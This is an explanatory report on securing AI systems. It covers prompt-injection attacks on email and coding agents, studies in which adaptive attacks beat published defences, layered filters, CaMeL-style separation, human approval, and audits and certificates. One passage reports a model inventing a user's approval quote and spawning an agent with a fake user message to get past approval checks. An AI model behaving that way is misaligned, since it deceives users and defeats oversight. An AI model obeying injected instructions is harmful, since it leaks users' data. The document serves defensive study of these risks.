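The team has to choose ε, the largest change it wants the model to withstand. A larger ε protects against stronger attacks but usually reduces accuracy on normal pictures. The repeated searches also slow training. The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, so a model that withstands faint noise across a whole picture may still fail when someone wears a T-shirt with a printed pattern. Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size will alter the answer.

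An ensemble of several models helps most when the models make different mistakes. If an attacker's pictures fool each of three models 10% of the time and the system follows the majority, the attacker fools the system 2.8% of the time when the models' mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when the same pictures fool all three. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, which is why MITRE asks for different architectures, features or training methods. A team can check for shared weaknesses before paying to run three models by building attacks against one and counting how many also fool the others.

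Input restoration cleans up a picture before the model sees it, for example by compressing it or removing noise. It is easy to add to an existing model, but it can erase details that matter, such as a faint mark on a medical scan. It often works against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know can search for changes to the picture that survive the compression. If the clean-up is random, the attacker can search for a change that works on average over many random versions. A fair test of this defence therefore has to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

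## Measures for language-model applications and agents

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. It can therefore treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction. Some measures in the catalogues are meant to help the model, or a separate filter, detect such attacks. Others limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

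In ATLAS, written guidelines, model alignment and most guardrails are meant to recognise attacks. Permissions, tool restrictions, separation of components, validation, human approval, memory hardening and resource limits limit the damage an attack can do. MITRE's guardrails entry includes both kinds of measure, since it covers permission checks as well as classifiers. The distinction matters because measures that rely on recognising attacks have performed badly in the hardest tests, and those tests barely cover the measures that limit damage.

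### Recognising an attack

Suppose again that an assistant summarises email, and a stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices.

Guidelines are the easiest defence to implement. The developer adds a few sentences to the prompt telling the model to treat the content of emails as information and never as instructions. Some developers also put special markers between trusted and untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after the email so that the model is more likely to follow it.

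In alignment training, the developer trains the model on many examples in which a document contains an instruction, and rewards it for continuing the user's task instead of following that instruction. It is uncertain how well this works against attacks unlike the examples. MITRE warns that later fine-tuning can undo the training, so a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work should test it again afterwards.

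A guardrail usually works in these steps:

1. The software fetches the email but doesn't yet show it to the main model.
2. A smaller model, trained on examples of injections and of ordinary text, gives the email a score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the email. Otherwise it adds the email to the prompt.
4. Another filter may check the main model's answer, or any action it proposes, before anything happens.

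The threshold is a compromise between catching injections and letting real mail through. A genuine message from the IT department telling staff to update their passwords today looks a lot like an injection, so a strict filter will block some legitimate messages.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can disguise an instruction so that a small filter can't decode it but the larger model it protects can. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares guardrails to the firewalls that companies put in front of insecure websites, which catch known attacks but don't repair the site.

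### Limiting what a deceived model can do

MITRE's "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" takes the opposite approach. Suppose an assistant can search mail, read a calendar and send messages.

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The prompt contains only text from the developer and the user, and all three tools are available.
2. The software adds the new messages. Some are from outside the company, so it marks the session as untrusted.
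3. The hidden instruction deceives the model, which tries to send the invoices to the attacker.
4. The software sees the mark and either refuses or asks the user to confirm.

The check in step 4 is ordinary program code that never reads the email, so no wording in the email can change the result. The drawback is that a user who wants the assistant to summarise a message and send the summary to a colleague has to confirm before the assistant sends it.

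In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C recommends concentrating on safeguards like this one, which don't depend on a language model. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search an employee's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. According to The Record, a security news site, the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

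The other measures limit different kinds of damage:

- **Least privilege** applies all the time, whether or not the session contains untrusted text.
- **Separation of components** keeps trouble in one place. MITRE recommends running an agent's code in an isolated environment with limited network access, and building that environment from a clean copy before each run.
- **Output validation** restricts what one component can pass to the next. If the part that reads email may return only a date and one of five categories, it has little room to pass on an attacker's instructions. MITRE wants this check to run outside the agent.
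- **Memory controls** record where each saved item came from and keep earlier versions. If a hostile web page has planted a false preference, the team can find it and restore the older state.
- **Spending limits** help against an injection that sends an agent into an expensive loop, but do almost nothing against theft, since forwarding one email costs very little.

Injected text can still make a model give a wrong answer when all of these measures are in place. For example, the assistant could leave a deadline out of a summary without using any forbidden tool.

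### Twelve published defences under attack

The harshest test of recognition so far is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of old attacks.

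All the new attacks followed the same loop: write an attack, see how the system responds, score the result and improve the attack. The researchers used three automated versions and an online competition with more than 500 people. One automated version used the model's internal calculations to choose better words, another trained a second model to write attacks, and the third repeatedly altered the most successful attacks so far.

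| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers around parts of the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds safety wording chosen by a computer search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
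| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not use the same tests for all of them.

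MetaSecAlign had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, but the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time on the same tasks. Keeping MELON's method secret didn't help much, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

These rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed against an ordinary company. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends a hostile email usually sees neither the score nor the assistant's answer. But the people in the competition had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

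Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers, who probably account for many of the attempted attacks a typical company sees.

All 12 defences try to recognise attacks or make the model resist them, and none takes away tools or permissions. The study is strong evidence against relying on recognition alone, but it doesn't test the damage-limiting measures in the catalogues.

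### A public competition to attack agents

Larger competitions have targeted agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which covered 22 models and allowed both direct attacks and injections hidden in data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one that focused on hidden injections. In that competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

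Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and one place where the participant could insert text. The participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened from the user.

Every model failed sometimes, with participants' success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The rate of successes stayed fairly steady throughout the competition, which suggests that participants weren't running out of ideas.

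More capable models were not clearly safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability, so a buyer can't skip injection tests just because a model is known to be capable.

The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers have to guess both. But a real attacker may be able to send the same email to thousands of people, and one success may be enough.

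### Success rates in 2026 system cards

Developers now publish the success rates of prompt-injection attacks in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. These figures have improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

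Those last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic also used 14 scenarios in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and attackers succeeded at least once in two of them and in 0.07% of all attempts on that model. Such a large drop is probably mostly real progress, although the attacks may have changed between the two tests.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because it uses its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results for three versions of GPT-5.6. An automated attacker trained by OpenAI succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks on the Sol version. Attacks hidden in web pages, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The figures for hidden attacks are the relevant ones for a company that lets an agent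 read outside documents. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol.

A low attack success rate can rise sharply when the attacker improves. Anthropic's September card includes two tests of agents that write code. Both used the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of attempts. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9%.

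Anthropic considers the stronger test much more favourable to attackers than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it later attacked. That is a good reason not to read 90.9% as the risk to a customer. The older Shade had also trained on these scenarios, so the same caution applies to the 2.7%, and the difference between the two results is due to the attacker.

Fixed lists of attacks have a similar problem. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from its competitions. In the September card, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed part of the test set-up, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. On the newer version, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer.

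Security companies also keep finding weaknesses in the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks in simulated office work on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to emphasise such results, but they are consistent with the other tests.

### The arithmetic of layers

Companies often respond to imperfect defences by using several at once. Suppose three filters each stop 70% of attacks. If they fail independently, 2.7% of attacks get through all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if they all miss the same attacks, the second and third filters add nothing and 30% get through.

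Most real cases are somewhere in between. The share that gets through is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is the share of attacks that pass the first filter, p₂ is the share of *those* that pass the second, and p₃ is the share of the remainder that pass the third. A supplier who tests a filter on its own finds out how it does as the first layer. A company that adds it as a second layer needs p₂, and can only get that by testing the layers together.

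Anthropic's stronger coding test gives some idea of p₂. The company ran it with and without "probes", filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Dividing the attack success rate with probes by the rate without them gives roughly the share of attacks that got past the probes, out of those that beat the model.

| Model | Success without filter | Success with filter | Share that also passed the filter |
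|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |

If the filter failed independently of the model, the last column would be about the same in every row. If Sonnet 5 had Opus 5's figure of 20%, attackers would have succeeded against it about 4% of the time with the filter on, but they succeeded almost 16% of the time. This is probably because Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks, and the attacks that beat it are subtle enough to get past the filter too. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the filter may work better on some models and some requests went to an older model during the test.

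Other tests also suggest shared failures. Dziemian and colleagues tested the other models in the competition against the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A company that uses one language model to check another should therefore not expect the second to catch most of the attacks that succeed against the first. Nasr and colleagues' attacks likewise got past combinations of filters.

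Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a more direct example. Its "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat both "independently". *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that an outside firm tested auto mode with 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a single attack for auto mode that got past both layers roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. His attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so there was little for a filter to recognise.

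The evidence is therefore closer to the 30% case than to the 2.7% case, at least when every layer judges text and the attacker is determined. For example, if the second and third filters each let through 81% of what reached them, as in the Sonnet 5 row, three filters that each block 70% on their own would together let through about 20%.

Extra filters also block more legitimate messages. If each of the three wrongly blocks 2% of them, and the errors are independent, together they block 5.9%. In the worst case, a company gets these extra false alarms with no more protection than one filter would provide.

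Safeguards can weaken each other. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like it may involve hacking, one of Anthropic's classifiers passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including all those that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Those requests may have been easier, since the classifier had picked out the others, but a team that tested only the new model would have missed the problem. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

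The number of attempts matters as much as the number of layers. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts on the same system tend to fail together, so the chance grows more slowly. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. This gives defenders a chance to step in, which a test that allows 200 attempts without interruption does not account for.

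Adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding another filter. OWASP, for example, advises enforcing limits in the mail server. The server can still fail, for instance if it is misconfigured, but that has little to do with how the attacker phrased the email.

### Separating instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds this idea into the whole agent. It uses two models, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes as a planner that never sees what the tools return and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but makes no decisions.

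Suppose the user writes, "Find the date of the meeting in Bob's last email and send it to Anna."

1. The planner reads only this request. It writes a short program: fetch Bob's last email, extract a date, send the date to Anna.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the date. It can't call any tools.
3. Before the program sends anything, a separate check looks at where each piece of data came from and whether the rules allow it to go to Anna.
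4. If the rules allow it, the program sends the date.

If Bob's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't add a step to the program. Clever wording doesn't change this, because the planner never reads the email.

The same benchmark paper distinguishes this kind of attack, which changes the agent's task, from one that keeps the task the same but gives the agent false content. CaMeL is much better suited to stopping the first kind. An attacker who controls Bob's email can still supply the wrong date, and Anna will receive it. A wrong meeting date is a nuisance, but if the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice, the false detail could be a bank account number.

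The checks in step 3 are more precise than ordinary isolation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated agent that is allowed to send email. An injection can still leak the agent's data in a normal-looking message. CaMeL can refuse to send that message because of where its contents came from. According to the paper, one weakness is that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

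The design prevents some useful work. The planner has to write the program before the system reads the email, so it can't easily handle a request like "do whatever Bob asks in his message". A programming agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next step has the same difficulty. Someone also has to write the rules on which data may go where, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate tasks. A team considering the design should run its typical tasks with and without it and compare how many finish. A company whose agents process invoices in a fixed sequence will probably see far fewer tasks fail than one whose agents do open-ended research.

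CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Five of those researchers had also worked on CaMeL, so some of the people who broke the filters think separation is worth pursuing. Based on their competition, Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions.

### Human approval

Human approval can stop an attack that has passed every filter, if the person can see that something is wrong. If the email assistant proposes to send 40 invoices to an unknown address, most users will refuse. Approval also works when nobody predicted the attack, whereas a filter or fixed rule may fail.

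To be useful, the request should show the action itself, including details such as the recipient and attachments, and should come from software outside the model, because a deceived model's description of the action isn't reliable. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its final reply met the organisers' criteria, which always included concealing the attack. Users can often see a full record of what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

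The model must also be unable to give the approval itself. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a case in which a deletion needed the user's explicit permission and the model made up a quotation from the user granting it. In another case, a second agent refused to post a code review without the user's approval, and Fable 5.1 started a new agent with a message that claimed to come from the user. Auto mode blocked that attempt. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored activity, and no attacker was involved in these examples. They are still a good reason to require approval through a button that only a person can press, since the model could have written any approval that appears as text in the conversation.

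The main practical objection to requiring human approval for an agent's actions is approval fatigue. A programmer whose agent asks permission 100 times a day, at ten seconds each, spends about 17 minutes a day answering. Nearly all the requests will be harmless, so the programmer will be tempted to click "yes" without reading them, which removes most of the protection but still causes delay.

Claude Code used to rely on such requests for user approval. Since mid-August 2026 its default has been auto mode, which replaces them with automatic checks. The change shows that at least one large developer prefers automatic checks for everyday work, but it doesn't measure how often tired users approve something harmful. Rehberger's result shows what a company can lose by relying on automatic checks, but users might not have stopped his attack either. Each step looked like ordinary troubleshooting,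 and a user who saw the steps one at a time could easily have approved them all.

MITRE's advice to match approval to the possible harm is probably the best answer to approval fatigue. It suggests very little oversight for small repetitive tasks, and approval by several people, even from different organisations, for the most serious ones. An email assistant could search and draft freely but ask before it sends anything to a new address. If it asks twice a day, the user has a reasonable chance of reading each request properly. Fixed rules should block actions that nobody would ever want to approve, without asking the user.

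### Can prompt injection be fixed?

David C doubts that developers can prevent prompt injection the way they prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, for example, the name field of a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. He argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, but the model doesn't enforce the distinction.

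He therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Organisations can reduce how often this happens and how much damage it does. If they can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in December 2025, when it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that the company now compares it to social engineering, in which a con artist manipulates an employee. Banks, for example, defend against such manipulation by training staff to spot fraud, but they also limit how much one clerk can transfer alone, because some clerk will eventually believe a convincing story.

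Academic researchers are less united. Nasr and colleagues still hope for reliable defences, but point out that no test can prove a defence secure, only fail to break it. CaMeL relies on the structure of the agent for security, so that certain attacks fail even if the model is completely fooled.

The main disagreement is about how much David C's argument proves. It explains why a model can't offer the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries do, but it doesn't show that the attack success rate has to stay high. The rate fell from 17.8% to 0.07% in Anthropic's screen-based tests, which suggests that training can make successful attacks much rarer. But the rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% under a stronger attacker, so a low rate gives little assurance about the next attack. A low rate may be good enough for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but if the assistant can pay invoices,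 the company should assume that somebody will eventually deceive the model, and should limit its permissions to keep the possible damage tolerable.

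## Putting the measures into force and checking them

A company that buys an email assistant may need another company to put the measures it has chosen in place. Bregkou gives four steps for using the AI Controls Matrix: scope, select, implement and assess. The first two steps produce a list of controls, and the last two usually take much longer because they involve suppliers, contracts and evidence.

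### Dividing the work between companies

The matrix has five roles, and the CSA publishes implementation guidelines for each. Suppose an insurer buys an email assistant from a software firm. A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Role in the matrix | Who it is here | Measures to own |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer of the language model | Training against injected instructions; attack tests; notice before replacing the model |
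| Orchestrated service provider | The service that connects the model to mail and tools | Limits on tool use; a record of every tool call |
| Application provider | The software firm | No outside images or links in answers; confirmation screens |
| Cloud service provider | The company that runs the servers | Keeping one customer's data apart from another's |
| AI customer | The insurer | Choosing which folders the assistant may read; removing access when staff leave; reading the logs |

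One company can have several roles. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, the CSA's definition of a model provider includes companies that train fine-tuned models. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its own claims letters, it also becomes responsible for testing that model against attacks.

A single measure can also need work from several companies. For logging, the orchestration service has to record each tool call, the software firm has to let customers see the records, and the insurer has to read them. If the insurer assumes its supplier is reading the logs, probably nobody is reading them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) advises suppliers to write down, for each relevant control, where their responsibility ends and the customer's begins. The insurer should ask for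 that document before it signs a contract.

### Settings, contracts and questionnaires

The insurer can turn its own measures into settings. For example, "Keep the assistant out of personnel files" becomes a list of blocked folders in the administrator's console, with a named person allowed to change it. Keeping such settings in a file with a version history helps the insurer trace changes.

Some banks' software teams go further and describe the whole system in a file that a program can check. FINOS warns in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that deployed systems often drift from the approved design, and that coding agents make this worse. Its remedy is CALM, a language for describing software architecture. A team gets approval for a design written in CALM, attaches controls to individual components, and then keeps checking the deployed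 code against the approved version. If a developer later gave the email assistant a component that fetches web pages, the check should reveal it.

Measures that the supplier controls belong in the contract, in wording that the insurer can test. The insurer can check in a few minutes that "the application will load no images from addresses that the model wrote", but a clause saying "the supplier will protect against prompt injection" is nearly impossible to enforce. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice of model changes, allow the insurer to run attack tests, and meet a deadline for fixing what the tests find.

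Buyers use questionnaires to find out what a supplier already does. The AI-CAIQ, the 320-question form that accompanies the matrix, lets a supplier answer once and publish the result. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) argues that this saves buyers from having to question each supplier separately. But the Cloud Security Alliance lets suppliers answer "yes" when a control still has minor gaps, if they document the gaps with a plan and a target date. Buyers should read these notes, record the target dates and ask again once they have passed.

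Asking suppliers about their security achieves little if the buyer will sign whatever they answer. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official study by the UK's technology department (DSIT), also included interviews with 44 organisations. One interviewee, at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business, had pointed out that a new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, but the business adopted it anyway. A large property company instead required new suppliers to have Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate for basic security that, unlike the standard Cyber Essentials, includes an outside technical assessment. The company wanted the Plus version so that it didn't have to rely on what suppliers reported about themselves.

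### Showing that a measure is running

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that suppliers gather policies, procedures, model documentation and risk assessments. These mostly show that a company has decided to adopt a measure. To show that the measure is running, the company needs evidence that the system itself produced, such as an export of the current settings, a log entry for a refused action or a dated test result.

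A configuration test produces this kind of evidence automatically. For the rule against outside images, the software firm could run a nightly script that displays an answer containing an image from the firm's own test server. If the server receives a request, the rule is off and the script raises an alarm. The script should give the display software a prepared answer instead of asking the model to write one, because the model might leave out the image and the test would then pass even with the rule switched off.

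Passing the test shows only that the rule worked on that system that night. An attacker might still get around it by using a link.

### What audits and certificates can prove

The CSA extended STAR, its programme for publishing security assessments, to AI in October 2025. Buyers of AI products may also come across ISO 42001 certificates and AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The table lists these alongside the tests a company can run itself.

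| Check | Who carries it out | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier | The supplier has made public statements about its controls |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | The CSA's AI software | The statements are complete and clear enough to pass |
| ISO 42001 | A certification body | The company has a working system for managing AI |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Depends on the date and route | At least the management system or the controls have had an outside audit |
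| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | One agent passed a set of tests and an audit |
| Configuration test | The system's operator | A setting worked at the time of the test |
| Red-teaming | Friendly attackers | These testers failed to do the specified harm in the time they had |

For the Valid-AI-ted badge, software scores a supplier's written answers for completeness, clarity and what the Cloud Security Alliance calls governance maturity. A supplier with weak security could therefore score well if its answers are well written.

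Level 2 has changed since it began in November 2025. At first a supplier needed an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score, so an outside auditor examined the management system but only software examined the answers about AI controls. The CSA has since written requirements for certification bodies to assess the matrix itself as part of an ISO audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now also lists routes through ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls. Two suppliers with the same Level 2 badge may have had very different checks, so a buyer should ask when and by which route each supplier earned it.

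A buyer should check the scope of an ISO 42001 certificate. The certificate held by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. It expressly does not allow the company to label its products, so customers can't treat it as a security rating for anything Auditdata sells. The auditor's next planned visit is up to a year after the certification decision, which is a long time for an AI product. ISO (2025) has published rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which should make audits by different firms more consistent.

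AIUC-1 comes closer to testing security. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections, data-leak attempts and other threats, and an auditor then reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs explains in *What is AIUC-1* that the tests give pass and fail rates for each risk category. A buyer should ask for those rates, because the certificate alone doesn't show whether the agent passed easily.

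The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises several doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The supplier also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated.

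AIUC's founders answer that careless certification would cost them money in insurance claims. This incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells. If a certified supplier never buys a policy, AIUC risks only its reputation. Even so, an AIUC-1 report on the exact agent a company plans to use is probably better evidence about prompt injection than an ISO 42001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

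The CSA also plans to add attack testing to its own programme. Security Boulevard reports that an annex on catastrophic risks, due in stages until the end of 2027, will include criteria for testing whether controls withstand jailbreaks and attempts to gain more privileges.

### How many organisations hold the certificates

There seems to be no public total for any of the AI certificates. The STAR Registry had more than 3,400 assessments in May 2026, but that figure includes assessments of ordinary cloud services. Security Boulevard names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as early entrants to the AI programme, and reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks. It also criticises the absence from the list of companies that sell security products for AI agents.

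BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026) describes Andesite as the third company in the world to reach Level 2, as of 28 January. That count is consistent with the other two companies named, but it comes from a summary of a company announcement, and more companies may have reached the level since.

An annual survey is the usual source for the number of ISO certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO 27001, but ISO 42001 isn't among the 16 standards it lists. AIUC-1 certifications may become easier to count, because SecurityBrief UK reports that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) now recognises certified organisations in its registry. The CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows that one of them makes a sales-coaching tool.

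### Red-teaming as a check on the whole system

MITRE divides a red-team exercise into planning, execution and assessment. For the insurer's email assistant, it might go as follows.

During planning, the insurer and its suppliers agree on what the testers may access, for example two test mailboxes for one week and no real customers' mail. They also agree on what counts as success, which here means getting a fake policy number from one of the mailboxes to a server the testers control. The testers must stop at once if real data appears.

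MITRE recommends measuring the effect on both the AI and the whole system. Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction in 30 of 100 emails, but the fake number never leaves the system because the application refuses to load the image. Reporting only the first result would make the system look unsafe, and reporting only the second would hide that the system depends on a single rule to stop the leak. The insurer needs both results to decide what to fix.

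During a test, automated tools can try many variations of an attack, while human testers adapt to the defences they meet. The testers record what each control did, even when an attack fails. Afterwards they remove their accounts, altered data and any lasting instructions they planted. This clean-up is especially important for an assistant with a memory, because a leftover test instruction could affect real users.

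Finally, each finding gets an owner, who fixes the problem and has the testers check the fix. MITRE suggests turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which repeat an old attack automatically after every change to the system. These tests show when somebody has accidentally undone a fix, but the team still needs people or software to look for new attacks. MITRE also recommends repeating the exercise when the system, its use or its surroundings change, which for a hosted assistant would include a new model from the supplier.

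### Catalogues in documented use

FINOS used its own catalogue to support its comments on AI practices proposed by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, and cited mitigations by number. The board had suggested logging a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before answering. FINOS wants banks to record decisions and actions instead, because the written reasoning may not match what the model did, and it cites mitigation MI-21 on auditing agents' decisions.

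FINOS also asks the board to accept open, machine-readable lists of controls as a legitimate way to follow its practices. FINOS publishes such a list, so it has an interest in the board's decision. Its example is a demonstration of a loan-approval process, presented by Olivier Poupeney and by James McLeod of the bank NatWest. The demonstration combines the catalogue's controls with CALM and workflow software to produce an auditable record. It shows that these parts can work together, but not how they perform in a bank's daily lending.

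FINOS has also matched its entries to a supervisors' toolkit from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. Under the toolkit's heading on cybersecurity and data protection, FINOS lists eight risks and eight mitigations. It codes six of the mitigations as preventive and two as detective. One of the detective mitigations, preserving the access controls of source data, sounds preventive, so the codes alone aren't a reliable way for a bank to sort its work. Under the heading on advanced AI systems, FINOS lists ten risks but no mitigations, so a bank has to look up measures risk by risk.

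Accounts from companies that have applied a catalogue are mostly short and promotional. Breakout Learning, an education company, announced that it had completed the STAR for AI Level 1 self-assessment, which required it to document how it designs, deploys, secures and monitors its AI systems. ElevenLabs says it sought AIUC-1 before other voice-AI companies partly because large customers want a documented basis for judging risk. Both accounts are good evidence that customers' expectations lead companies to adopt these catalogues, but they are weak evidence about security because a company has little reason to publish the problems an assessment found.

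### How common AI security measures are

The best recent figures come from a UK survey that Ipsos ran for DSIT and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos questioned a randomly chosen sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, then weighted the answers to represent organisations of all sizes.

Of the businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos then asked these three groups whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" from using AI (DSIT technical report, 2026).

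| Answer | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 27% |
| No, but may introduce them within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| No, and no plans to | 31% | 28% |

People in the middle group chose the answer "we may implement these". DSIT describes them as planning to introduce such practices, which is much stronger, so the 38% is a poor forecast of how many will do so.

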